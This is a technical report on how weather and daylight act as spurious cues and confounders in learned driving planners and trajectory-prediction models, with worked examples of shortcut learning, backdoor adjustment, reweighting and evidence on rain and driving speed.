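# Weather and time of day as sources of spurious correlation in learned driving and trajectory-prediction models

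## Weather, daylight and what a driving model can wrongly learn from them

Automated cars increasingly rely on models that engineers train on recordings of driving on real streets rather than program rule by rule. In these recordings, weather and daylight change along with how many cars are out, which roads they use and how fast people drive. A model can therefore learn to choose a manoeuvre by how the scene looks, even where the look has no bearing on which manoeuvre is right. Such a model works only while the look and the traffic keep varying together as they did in the recordings. This is an example of a more general fault in machine learning, called learning from spurious correlation.

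### Planners and trajectory-prediction models

A planner is a learned model that outputs the path or controls of the vehicle it drives. An end-to-end planner works directly from sensor data. The dataset *PAVE* (2025) sets a typical task. The planner receives images from several cameras, the car's own motion over the past 6 seconds and a label for the intended direction, and must output 100 points giving the car's positions over the next 5 seconds, at 20 per second. Other planners also take in radar, detailed maps or LiDAR (laser ranging), and some output steering and throttle instead of a path.

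A trajectory-prediction model forecasts the paths of other road users so that a planner can rule out paths for its own vehicle that would end in a collision. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible inputs into past tracks of the road users, raw sensor data, and high-definition maps of lanes, crossings and stop signs. The model may predict one path per road user or several with probabilities attached, since a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either. Many of these models receive no images. If a model has only tracks and maps, weather and darkness can affect its predictions only indirectly.

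Both kinds of model get their inputs and their training targets from recordings. To train a trajectory-prediction model, engineers cut a recording at some moment, give the model what came before, and penalise the distance between its forecast and what the road user did next. Planners mostly learn by imitation learning, in which the model is trained to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert driver. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the dominant source of supervision. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the model learns to map each observation to the action the expert took at that moment.

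In this procedure, the model gets no information about why the expert acted. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian under a grey sky, the recording contains the pedestrian, the sky and the braking, but it doesn't indicate that only the pedestrian mattered. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) states more formally that behavioural cloning trains a model to predict actions from observations without taking account of what causes what.

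### Confounders, spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) opens with the observation that roads are bright and busy by day but dark and empty at night, and later describes a simulator experiment based on it. The time of day affects brightness through the sun and traffic through human activity, but neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. Time of day is therefore a confounder, a factor that causes two other things and so makes them vary together. In a causal graph, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, a confounder *C* has an arrow to each of the two variables it confounds.

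The link between brightness and traffic is then a spurious correlation, a statistical link between two things neither of which causes the other. The correlation is real, despite the word "spurious". It holds on most days in most towns, and a person guessing the traffic from a photograph of the sky would do well to use it. But it can fail when circumstances change, because no causal connection keeps it in place.

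Suppose that the expert drivers in the recordings go slowly in heavy traffic and faster on an empty road. A planner that slows down whenever the picture is bright will match them most of the time without attending to a single car. Such a rule is a shortcut: a model learns it from a spurious correlation, and it works on the training data and fails when the correlation changes. One evening a concert ends at eleven, the road fills, and the shortcut calls for the speed of an empty road. (The arithmetic by which training can reward this rule belongs to the theory of the subject.)

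*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the general problem, distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that exist only in the data. Daylight and traffic are correlated in the world because both depend on the time of day, so even a perfect sample of all driving would contain the correlation. If a company happened to record rain only in one hilly city, it would create a further link, between wet roads and steep ones, that exists only in its data. More varied recording can remove the link between rain and hills, but it can only weaken the link between daylight and traffic, because midnight jams are rare however long the fleet drives.

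Planners trained by imitation suffer from a version of this fault called causal confusion, in which the model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain it with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. They imagine two networks of identical design, one trained on images that include the dashboard and the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. Because braking lasts for more than an instant, a lit lamp strongly predicts that the driver will still be braking a moment later, so the first network learns to brake only when the lamp is on. Both networks fit the recordings, but the first drives badly on the road because no expert is there to press the pedal and light the lamp.

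A driving model can wrongly learn to rely on scenery. *CADET* (2026), a method for auditing planners, describes models that tie their decisions to a roadside object or building façade that happened to be there when the expert acted. *CausalVAD* (2026) gives the example of a planner trained on data in which other cars brake mostly at intersections. The planner may learn to slow down for the intersection, whether or not anyone in front is braking. A bright sky or a wet windscreen is a similar cue, but it covers the whole image and lasts for the whole drive.

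The word "confounder" has two meanings in this literature. In causal inference it means a common cause, as above. Machine-learning papers often apply it to any unwanted cue, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses both meanings in one discussion, calling the brake lamp "the confounding variable" and also describing a hidden confounder that affects two variables at once. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine use only the causal meaning. Their confounder is the previous state of the scene together with the previous action, which lit the lamp and also makes braking likely now. They call the lamp itself a "nuisance variable". In the case of the bright, busy road, the loose usage would make brightness the confounder, while the causal usage makes it the hour.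 From here on, this report uses "confounder" only in the causal sense and calls brightness a cue.

### Distribution shift, and the tests that can miss a shortcut

A shortcut does no visible harm until conditions change. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is tested or used. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, a collection of datasets made to study it, observe that these conditions seldom match in practice. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, define spurious correlations as those that do not survive natural shifts, meaning shifts that turn up in passively collected data. A stop sign with chipped edges and a traffic jam at midnight are natural in this sense, but a green stop sign is not.

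A driving model can also cause the change itself. A planner that strays a little from the expert's line meets views that are rare in the recordings, responds to them poorly, and strays further. The brake lamp causes errors in this way even when the outside world stays the same, because the planner's own actions, rather than the expert's, now decide whether the lamp comes on. The planner cannot alter the daylight or the weather, so a shortcut based on either is exposed only when an unusual combination occurs naturally or a tester creates one.

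An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording. The output does not affect what happens next, so the test is easy to run and repeat, but as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, it cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the model recovers from them. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a mixture of the two, in which the car under test receives simulated views that depend on its own movements, while the other cars replay recorded paths and do not react to it.

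The most common open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between a predicted path and the recorded one over a stated number of seconds. For *H* predicted points it is

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_i-x_i)^2+(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}$$

where the hats mark the prediction. If a model offers several possible paths, researchers often score only the one closest to the recording, a variant they call minADE. An average hides a good deal. Take the 100 points of the *PAVE* task. A path that is perfect for four seconds and then 10 metres off for the last second has an ADE of 2 metres, and so has a path that runs 2 metres to one side throughout. The first might mean a missed stop at a junction, the second a wheel in the next lane. Guan, Liu and colleagues add that the recorded path is only one driver's choice on one occasion, so that a safe alternative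 can score badly.

A planner with a better open-loop score can drive worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained planners in the near-photorealistic game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without a record of the car's own past positions. The planner with the record had the better open-loop score, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 on held-out recordings (lower is better). When it had to drive, it scored 144.92 against 268.95 for distance, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The spread around the collision figures is wide, so their exact ratio means little, but the planner with the record did worse on all three driving measures.

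Held-out recordings usually come from the same fleet and streets as the training data, so they contain the same link between brightness and traffic, and a planner that relies on that link passes the test. Closed-loop testing alone can also miss the problem. If the simulated roads are busy by day and empty at night, the planner can drive for hours without meeting heavy traffic in the dark or an empty road in daylight.

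### Three ways in which weather and light act

Weather and light affect what sensors can detect. Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce the contrast of camera images and add noise. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that scattering makes LiDAR data sparse and unstable, while radar is less affected but gives only coarse shapes. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) also lists sun glare as a hazard, so visibility can be poor in daylight too. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that LiDAR works in complete darkness but loses range and accuracy in heavy rain or snow. If a LiDAR-only model does worse on dry nights than on dry days, poor visibility is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Trajectory-prediction models that take in only tracks are affected indirectly, because they are trained on clean tracks but receive noisy or broken ones from the perception system on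 the road.

Weather and light also change how people drive. Cars take longer to stop on a wet road because the tyres grip less, so a careful driver slows down and leaves a larger gap. On an unlit road at night, the same driver may slow down because the headlights light only a short stretch ahead. In these cases the conditions cause the manoeuvre. A planner that slows on a wet road has learned a real effect, and removing every sign of rain from its input would make it worse. However, a camera records only part of the cause. Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, a causal analysis of dashcam recordings, list road surface, the severity of the weather and the driver's intent among the things that such footage does not reveal. A model trained on it has to judge how slippery a road is from how wet it looks, which is not always a reliable guide.

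Weather and light vary together with traffic, place and the mix of road users. Li and Ortiz found that weather, time of day, type of scene and demand were correlated in their data, with some combinations very rare. They tried to isolate the effect of rain on traffic at urban intersections in peak hours by backdoor adjustment, a formula that estimates a causal effect by averaging over the values of a measured confounder. Rain was associated with slightly thinner traffic, with a difference of −0.036 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to −0.024) between 1,840 rainy stretches of recording and 7,681 clear ones. The estimate is fragile because the causal graph their software learned from the data had no direct arrow from weather to traffic, and because the adjustment also held constant the total number of objects in view, which presumably includes the vehicles that make up the traffic. Li and Ortiz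 offer such figures as hypotheses.

Only this third way produces a purely false cue. If the brightness of the sky changes but the visible traffic, the clarity of the view and the grip of the road do not, the right manoeuvre stays the same, and a planner whose output changes is using a shortcut. The distinction between real and false cues is less sharp for rain than for daylight. If rain keeps people at home, it is an indirect cause of thin traffic, and the correlation is not spurious in the strict sense. But a planner that infers an empty road from rain will still be wrong when traffic is heavy despite the rain, as on the evening of a football match.

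A failure in rain or at night may come from any of these sources. For example, a planner might brake too late behind a queue of cars outside a concert hall at eleven at night, in drizzle. Its cameras may have detected the last car too late. It may have detected the car in time but braked as if the road were dry, because its training included few wet roads. Or it may have had a clear view and enough grip but kept going because the streets in its training data were always empty after dark. The crash report would be the same in each case, as would a table of scores by weather and hour, but the repairs differ. The first case needs better sensors, the second needs more training on wet roads, and the third needs some way to stop the planner from associating darkness with empty streets.

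Test data can make these causes even harder to separate. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses the vehicle-motion part of the *Shifts* data, whose test recordings come from cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and also add rain, sleet and snow. If a model's overall error rises on this test set, either the unfamiliar streets or the weather could be responsible. One cause can also contribute to another. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to pick up shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, as in a night-time camera image where the cars are much harder to detect than the darkness.

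## Theory of why training rewards the false cue

Training scores a model only by how closely its outputs fit the recordings. Whether the model learns a shortcut therefore depends largely on how often the false cue (such as brightness as a predictor of traffic) fits the recordings, how often the true cue does, and which cue is right when they conflict.

### The causal graph

A causal graph of the problem needs only four variables: the hour of day, brightness, traffic density and the expert's manoeuvre, which in this example is either slowing down or keeping to the normal speed. The hour of day is the confounder, and it affects both brightness and traffic density. Traffic density affects the manoeuvre directly, but brightness does not. Ding and colleagues build a formal decision model around the hidden confounder in such a graph.

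Brightness and the manoeuvre still vary together because the hour affects both. It changes the brightness directly and the manoeuvre through traffic. In causal inference, this route from brightness to the manoeuvre is a backdoor path, because its first arrow points into brightness. Using the resulting correlation reduces a planner's training error just as using a causal one would.

*Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a causal graph for pedestrians in which the environment (the layout of the place and the other people in it) affects both the past path and the future path. If many people in the training data turn left at a crossroads, the model may learn to associate crossroads with left turns and predict wrongly at one where people turn right. The environment is therefore a confounder, but it is also a direct cause of where people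 walk next. Rain has both roles for drivers too. Brightness is a clearer example because it does not have both roles in the four-variable graph.

### A worked example

Suppose that heavy and light traffic are equally common, and that 95% of recordings show either a bright, busy road or a dark, quiet one. The expert always slows down in heavy traffic and never in light traffic, so the model can predict the manoeuvre by judging whether traffic is heavy. Besides brightness, the model has an estimate of traffic based on the vehicles it detects, which is right 90% of the time. For a given level of traffic, errors in this estimate are independent of brightness.

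In 10,000 recordings, both cues are then right 8,550 times, only brightness 950 times, only the reading 450 times, and neither 50 times. The cues disagree in 1,400 recordings, and brightness is right in 68% of those. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore always follows brightness. Its accuracy is 95%, compared with 90% for following the reading, and its decisions don't depend on the detected vehicles.

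If the link reverses, so that brightness matches traffic in only 5% of cases, this classifier's accuracy drops to 5%, while the accuracy of the reading alone stays at 90%. A full reversal is unlikely on real roads, but the classifier gets every busy night wrong, when the reading alone would be right nine times in ten.

Comparing odds in this way is valid when the two cues are independent given the answer. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves the general rule for a yes-or-no target *Y*, a stable cue *S* and an unstable cue *U*:

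$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y\mid S,U)=\operatorname{logit}P(Y\mid S)+\operatorname{logit}P(Y\mid U)-\operatorname{logit}P(Y)$$

Here logit *p* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The last term is zero when both answers are equally common. Brightness contributes ln 19, or 2.94, and the reading ln 9, or 2.20. When they agree, the sum is 5.14, a probability of 99.4%. When they conflict, the difference is 0.75 in favour of brightness, which corresponds to the 68% above.

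A planner usually outputs a speed or a path rather than a yes or no. Suppose the expert drives at 20 km/h in heavy traffic and 50 km/h in light traffic. If training penalises squared error, the best output is the average of the two speeds, weighted by their probabilities. When the model detects heavy traffic, that average is about 20 km/h by day and 40 km/h in the dark, even for the same detected cars. If training penalises absolute error instead, the best output is the median, which is 50 km/h in the dark.

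### A weaker link, and a poorer view

When brightness matches traffic in 85% of recordings, its odds of being right fall to 5.67 to 1, below the reading's 9 to 1. The best classifier now follows the reading and is 90% accurate whether the link between brightness and traffic holds or reverses. Because the best classifier in this symmetrical example follows the more accurate cue whenever the two disagree, a small change in the data can switch it from one cue to the other.

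The shortcut still affects a planner that outputs speeds. At night, when the reading is heavy traffic, the probability of heavy traffic is 61%, and the speed that minimises expected squared error is about 32 km/h. By day, the same reading gives about 21 km/h. A test that measured only whether the model recognised heavy traffic would miss this difference.

Now suppose darkness also makes the vehicles harder to detect, so that the reading is right 90% of the time by day but only 80% at night. At night, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1, below the 5.67 to 1 for brightness. The best classifier therefore follows the reading by day, but ignores it at night and always predicts light traffic. It uses the shortcut only when the vehicles are harder to detect. Better cameras would remove the shortcut here, even though the recordings would still contain the false link.

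If the link reverses, this classifier scores 90% by day and 15% at night. Using the reading alone, it would have scored 80% at night, so poor visibility accounts for 10 of the 75 lost points and the shortcut for the other 65. A tester could easily blame the camera for the whole drop.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, derive a similar rule for continuous quantities. In their linear model, a true cue determines the target apart from some random noise, and the target in turn determines a false cue, again with noise. The weights that minimise the squared training error give the true cue the share

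$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

where the numerator is the variance of the noise on the false cue, and the other term in the denominator is the variance of the noise on the true one. With equal noise, each cue gets half the weight. If the noise on the true cue doubles in standard deviation, its variance quadruples and its share falls to a fifth. The use of both cues is no accident, because their noise partly averages out: with equal noise, the mixture has half the error of the true cue alone. The fit to driving is loose, since the noise on the true cue in this model lies between the cue and the target, whereas fog and darkness corrupt the measurement of the cue. The direction of the effect is the same as in the worked example.

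### What trained networks do

These calculations describe the best possible fit to the training data. A real network adjusts its weights in many small steps and may not reach that fit, but in simple tests it comes close. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* includes an experiment much like the worked example. The stable cue was right 75% of the time, while the unstable cue was right 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A three-layer network with ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test set, almost exactly what it would score by using the unstable cue alone. Training designed to find cues whose relation to the answer stays constant raised the score to 74.9%.

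*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) had obtained a similar result with images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The shape of the digit matched the label 75% of the time, while the colour matched it 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained on the same images in grey had accuracies of 73.5% and 73.0%. Using colour alone would have given the ordinary network an accuracy of about 10% in the test, so it probably used shape to some extent.

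A network may also learn the false cue first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that this happens early in training if

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

In this formula, α is the match rate of the false cue (not the weight in the previous formula), and the two βs are the strengths of the false and true cues. At a match rate of 95%, the false cue must be at least 1.11 times as strong as the true one for the network to rely on it first. At 85%, it must be at least 1.43 times as strong. A network can therefore start out relying on brightness even where the true cue is the better one in the end. The proof does not strictly define "strength", and nobody can simply look it up for a camera image. But brightness probably has the advantage, because a network can compute average brightness by adding up pixels,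 while counting vehicles takes many layers of processing.

Longer training only partly helps. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a false cue slows learning of the true one when it is easier to learn, and can slow it considerably even when the two are similarly difficult. Networks eventually learn the true cue if the false correlation is imperfect, but they keep the false cue in their internal representation, so the output layers can still use it.

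Larger networks also rely more on the false cue in some cases and less in others. Sreekumar and Boddeti generated data from a causal graph with two binary variables and varied the share of examples in which the link between them was absent. When the true cue was easy to learn, ordinary training was robust to the false link until about 99% of the examples contained it. When the true cue was difficult to learn but could in principle give perfect answers, larger networks were more robust. When it could not give perfect answers, larger networks relied more on the false cue, especially if few examples broke the link. The worked example is of this last kind, because its reading is wrong one time in ten. One explanation, given in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, is that a very large network can memorise the exceptions one by one. In the worked example, such a network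 could fit the few busy nights in its training data without learning anything about busy nights in general.

### Backdoor adjustment

An analyst who wants to know whether brightness has any effect on the manoeuvre can block the backdoor path. The formula is

$$P(Y\mid do(x))=\sum_{z}P(Y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

The expression *do*(*x*) means that someone sets *x* to a value from outside, rather than waiting for recordings in which it has that value. The variable *z* is the confounder or another measured variable that blocks the path.

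In the worked example, *x* is brightness, *Y* is slowing down, and *z* can be the true traffic density, which lies on the only path between them. The expert slows down in 95% of bright recordings and 5% of dark ones, an apparent effect of 90 percentage points. To adjust for traffic, the analyst takes the expert's behaviour at each level of traffic and gives both levels equal weight, since they are equally common. The probability of slowing down is then 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both bright and dark scenes, so the apparent effect disappears.

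The formula works only if someone has measured *z*. *CausalTAD* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to taxi routes, where a hidden "road preference" influences both the trips that passengers request and the routes that drivers take. This preference combines weather, road type, speed limit and other factors. Nobody records it, so *CausalTAD* trains neural networks to approximate the sum.

Adjusting for an imperfect measurement of traffic removes only part of the spurious effect of brightness. Suppose the analyst has no record of the true traffic and adjusts instead for the model's reading of it, which is right 90% of the time. The apparent effect of brightness falls from 90 points to 67, although the true effect is zero. Some of the effect remains because, among cases with the same reading, brightness still helps predict the true traffic.

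Every combination of *x* and *z* must also occur in the data. The hour would be a bad choice for *z* because it almost fixes the brightness, and no recording shows daylight at midnight. Traffic is a better choice, but only if the fleet has recorded some busy nights. Without them, the term for slowing down in darkness and heavy traffic is undefined. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such gaps become more likely as the inputs have more dimensions. Four kinds of weather, four times of day, ten types of road and three levels of traffic make 480 combinations, and many will be rare.

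### Reweighting the recordings

Engineers can remove the same link during training by letting some recordings count for more than others. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each example with label *y* and unwanted attribute *v* the weight

$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

For the original example, with a match of 95%, the weights are as follows.

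| Brightness and traffic | Recordings | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, heavy | 4,750 | 0.53 | 2,500 |
| Bright, light | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Dark, heavy | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Dark, light | 4,750 | 0.53 | 2,500 |

In the weighted data, brightness matches traffic exactly half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. The reading's odds remain 9 to 1, so the best classifier follows the reading. Makar and colleagues prove more generally that, on data weighted this way, the best predictor depends only on the part of the input that the label affects, and its expected error stays the same however the link between the label and the unwanted attribute changes. Their proof assumes that neither the label nor the attribute causes the other and that the model can recover the relevant part of the input completely.

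The reweighted classifier scores 90% on ordinary held-out recordings, compared with 95% for its predecessor. A team that judged the models by that score alone would reject the reweighted classifier, even though it is the better model.

Reweighting doesn't compensate for poor visibility. If the reading is right 80% of the time at night, the reweighted classifier is also right 80% of the time at night, however strongly time of day and the label are linked. Reweighting also doesn't stop the model from using darkness. According to *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), the unwanted attribute no longer predicts the label by itself after such a correction, but a model can still use features that combine it with information about the label. This is useful in driving, because two white spots on a dark road are probably headlights, and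 a model needs to know that it is dark to interpret them.

The weighting increases variance, because half the total weight now rests on 500 of the 10,000 recordings. Any peculiarity of those 500, such as a single street where most of the busy nights occurred, has a large influence. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted set is equivalent to about 1,900 equally weighted recordings. With a match of 99.9%, there would be five busy nights, each with a weight of 500, and the effective size would be about 40. Makar and colleagues acknowledge the high variance and, to reduce it, penalize representations that differ between values of the unwanted attribute.

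If the fleet never recorded a busy night, *P*(*y*, *v*) is zero for that combination and the weight is undefined. Training on the recordings then rewards the wrong rule. All 5,000 night recordings have light traffic, but the reading wrongly gives heavy traffic in 500 of them. A model that learns to ignore detected vehicles after dark and predict light traffic makes no errors on these recordings. Weighting the existing recordings cannot correct this. Engineers can either build into the model the assumption that the reading means the same at night as by day, or obtain examples of busy nights.

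### Why a model should not ignore weather altogether

Some methods try to remove all information about the weather from the model's internal representation. A common technique trains a second network to predict the weather from that representation and penalises the model when the prediction is correct. If the removal succeeds and the rest of the planner has no other input, the planner must treat wet and dry roads alike.

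A planner should not ignore rain, because a wet road lengthens the braking distance and so lowers the safe speed. A planner that cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones has to output one speed for both. If it is trained with squared error, that speed will fall somewhere in between, too fast for the wet road and needlessly slow for the dry one. The planner would still pass a test that checked whether its output stayed constant when the weather changed.

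Several theorems describe this conflict in general terms. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (2019) proves that a model cannot have both perfect invariance and the best accuracy when the input determines the label and the label and recording condition are statistically dependent. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, show that dependence between the target and the attribute to be ignored can prevent any learning algorithm from producing a representation that reveals everything about the target and nothing about the attribute.

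These results apply to any statistical dependence, whether the link is false or real. In the daylight example, heavy traffic makes up 95% of the bright recordings and 5% of the dark ones. A model whose outputs are statistically independent of brightness must report heavy traffic equally often in both. If it reports heavy traffic in a share *q* of cases, its error rate is at least 0.95 − *q* by day and *q* − 0.05 at night. The average is at least 45%, so even a model that could count every car perfectly would be at most 55% accurate under this constraint. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) derives a comparable bound for models that move from one set of conditions to another. It calls methods that learn representations independent of the conditions while minimising error in the original conditions "fundamentally flawed" when the mix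 of labels differs. Makar and colleagues likewise warn that without the weights, their penalty produces inaccurate models. Once the weights have made heavy traffic equally common by day and by night, requiring independence from brightness no longer limits accuracy.

Deleting a false cue from the inputs can also reduce accuracy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses noiseless linear regression in which the false cue is a combination of the true ones. When there are too few training examples to determine the weight of every true cue, the false cue can supply part of the missing information. In one small case, with three true cues and a single training example, the model that kept the false cue estimated one weight exactly but estimated another less accurately than the model without it did. Whether deletion helps therefore depends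 on which true cues matter in the conditions where the model will drive.

For rain, the weights should remove the link between weather and traffic but keep the link between weather and speed. An engineer can do this by replacing *y* in the formula with traffic density and letting *v* stand for a wet or dry road. In the weighted data, a wet road no longer predicts thin traffic, but at any given density the experts still drive more slowly when the road is wet. Training on these data therefore encourages a planner to brake earlier in rain, but not to treat rain as a sign of an empty road. Weighting by the manoeuvre itself would remove both links, and the car could then brake too late on a wet road and slide into the queue ahead.

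## Evidence from recorded driving and from vehicles in use

A planner should slow down on a wet road, and records of ordinary driving give some idea of how people do it. Simply comparing wet and dry days is unreliable, because different people may drive in heavy rain, and on different roads. Ahmed and Ghasemzadeh (2018), in *The impacts of heavy rain on speed and headway Behaviors*, avoided both problems with data from SHRP2, an American project that recorded people's everyday driving. They identified rainy trips by wiper use, then compared them with clear-weather trips by the same driver, in the same vehicle, on the same route.

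Drivers were 23% more likely to drop more than 5 km/h below the speed limit in light rain, and 29% more likely in heavy rain. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a driving simulator, shortens this to a 23–29% rise in the probability of speed reduction in rain, which could easily be misread as people driving a quarter slower. The original figures measure how often drivers fell below that threshold, not how much they slowed down. The matching of wet and dry trips also does not account for the hour, so traffic explains part of the difference if some of the wet trips fell in busier periods than the dry ones.

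### Rain, speed and traffic

Allain, Gamboa and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Weather Conditions Consequences on Road Trafficking Behaviors*, tried to hold traffic constant as well. They used 256,832 GPS speed observations from cars on 2,070 stretches of road around Toulouse, collected over 107 days in the winter of 2009–10. For each speed recorded in rain, they looked for a speed on the same stretch within the five minutes before the rain began. Such pairs were rare, so they also accepted a dry speed from the same few minutes of another day, assuming that traffic at a given time varies little from day to day.

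In the model they chose, rain has no effect on slow traffic and a growing effect on fast traffic:

$$V_{\text{rain}}=V_{\text{dry}}-\beta\,(V_{\text{dry}}-\alpha F)\quad\text{when } V_{\text{dry}}\ge\alpha F$$

Here *F* is the usual free-flow speed on that stretch, α is the threshold as a share of *F*, and β sets how strongly drivers slow down above it. With illustrative values of 0.6 for α, 0.2 for β and 100 km/h for *F*, cars that would travel at 100 km/h in dry weather travel at 92 km/h in rain, while cars that would travel at 60 km/h do not slow down.

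The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the formula suggests. Allain and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, which could change speeds at any level, and the threshold model had about 14% more error on held-out data. They preferred the threshold model because it has the same form on every road and agrees with the theory that drivers already going slowly ignore the rain. If that theory is right, a planner that subtracts a fixed amount from its speed whenever the road is wet will drive too slowly in a traffic jam.

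Rain also changes traffic. According to *Effects of rain on freeway traffic in Southern California*, light rain cut free-flow speed by 5.7% and capacity, the greatest flow the road can carry, by 8.65%. Medium rain cut them by 11.71% and 17.4%, and heavy rain by slightly less, 10.22% and 15.34%. Drivers left longer gaps between vehicles. Traffic got worse upstream of the rain but hardly changed downstream, as expected if the wet stretch acts as a bottleneck.

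Rain can therefore make traffic denser on one road and lighter on another. Li and Ortiz found slightly lighter traffic in rain at the urban intersections in their dashcam data, while a motorway camera upstream of a shower might record a queue. A model trained on either set of recordings could learn a link between rain and traffic that is reversed in the other. Drivers' responses to rain may also vary by region. *Effects of rain on traffic operations on Florida freeways* tested whether earlier findings held in the south-eastern United States, because people who know the local weather may react to it differently. In hourly data from two stretches of freeway in Jacksonville, mean speeds were again lower in rain.

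### Traffic density and the prediction of lane changes

If weather and daylight affect how people drive, they may also affect how well a model can predict it. In *Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior*, Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues (2020) set out to study how "external conditions" affect the prediction of sideways movement, such as lane changes. They define these conditions as slowly changing circumstances that apply to every vehicle in the scene, and list weather, time of day, traffic density and country. They measured only the effect of traffic density, because their recordings did not vary enough in the others.

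The recordings came from highD, a dataset of about 45,000 km of driving filmed by drone above six stretches of German motorway. The model first estimates whether a car will stay in its lane or change lanes to the left or right, and then predicts its sideways position over the next 5 seconds. Its inputs were numerical descriptions of the vehicles' movements and surroundings, not images. The median sideways error at 5 seconds was under 0.18 metres.

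Wirthmüller and colleagues then plotted the error against traffic density, in vehicles per kilometre per lane. As density increased, the error fell for cars that stayed in their lane but rose or stayed about the same for cars that changed lane. They suggest that drivers in dense traffic drift towards the marking for some time and then cut across abruptly when a gap opens, which is harder to predict than a smooth change on an open road. Their measurements support this, since lane changes in dense traffic took longer and reached a higher peak sideways speed.

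These results matter for comparisons of day and night. If the same model ran on an emptier road after dark, its error would probably rise for cars staying in lane and might fall for lane changes, even though the model gets no images and cannot respond to darkness. Whether the overall error rose or fell would depend on how many cars changed lane. Wirthmüller and colleagues conclude that prediction systems could benefit from information about external conditions, but they measured how the error varies with traffic density, not how much a model improves when given density as an input.

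They rely on earlier work in driving simulators for weather. Two studies of fog found that people left a larger gap to the car in front, but one found lower speeds and the other found hardly any change in speed. The second study also found that people drove more slowly on wet or icy roads, though difficult road geometry had a larger effect than weather overall.

### What the recordings leave out

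The highD dataset has no rain, fog or snow because it was filmed from a drone, which needs good visibility and safe flying weather. All its recordings come from German motorways between 9 am and 8 pm on weekdays. A model trained on highD cannot learn to associate rain with empty roads, but it also gets no examples of how people drive in rain, and reweighting the existing recordings cannot supply them.

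In a dataset that includes night and rain, these conditions may still be correlated with location. Descriptions of datasets often give the percentage of night scenes, but detecting this correlation requires a count of night scenes for each city and type of road. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 scenes from two cities, all the night scenes come from city B, and a model's error depends only on the city.

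| Scenes | Number | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| City A, day | 500 | 1.0 m |
| City B, day | 400 | 1.5 m |
| City B, night | 100 | 1.5 m |

The average error is 1.22 metres by day and 1.5 metres by night, so the model appears to do 23% worse in the dark, although darkness made no difference. Comparing day and night within city B removes this false effect, but the model's error in city A at night cannot be calculated because no scenes were recorded there after dark. A model trained on these scenes could also learn to use darkness as a shortcut. If traffic keeps left in city B and right in city A, every night scene has left-hand traffic, and a model that relied on darkness could steer towards the wrong side of the road at night in city A.

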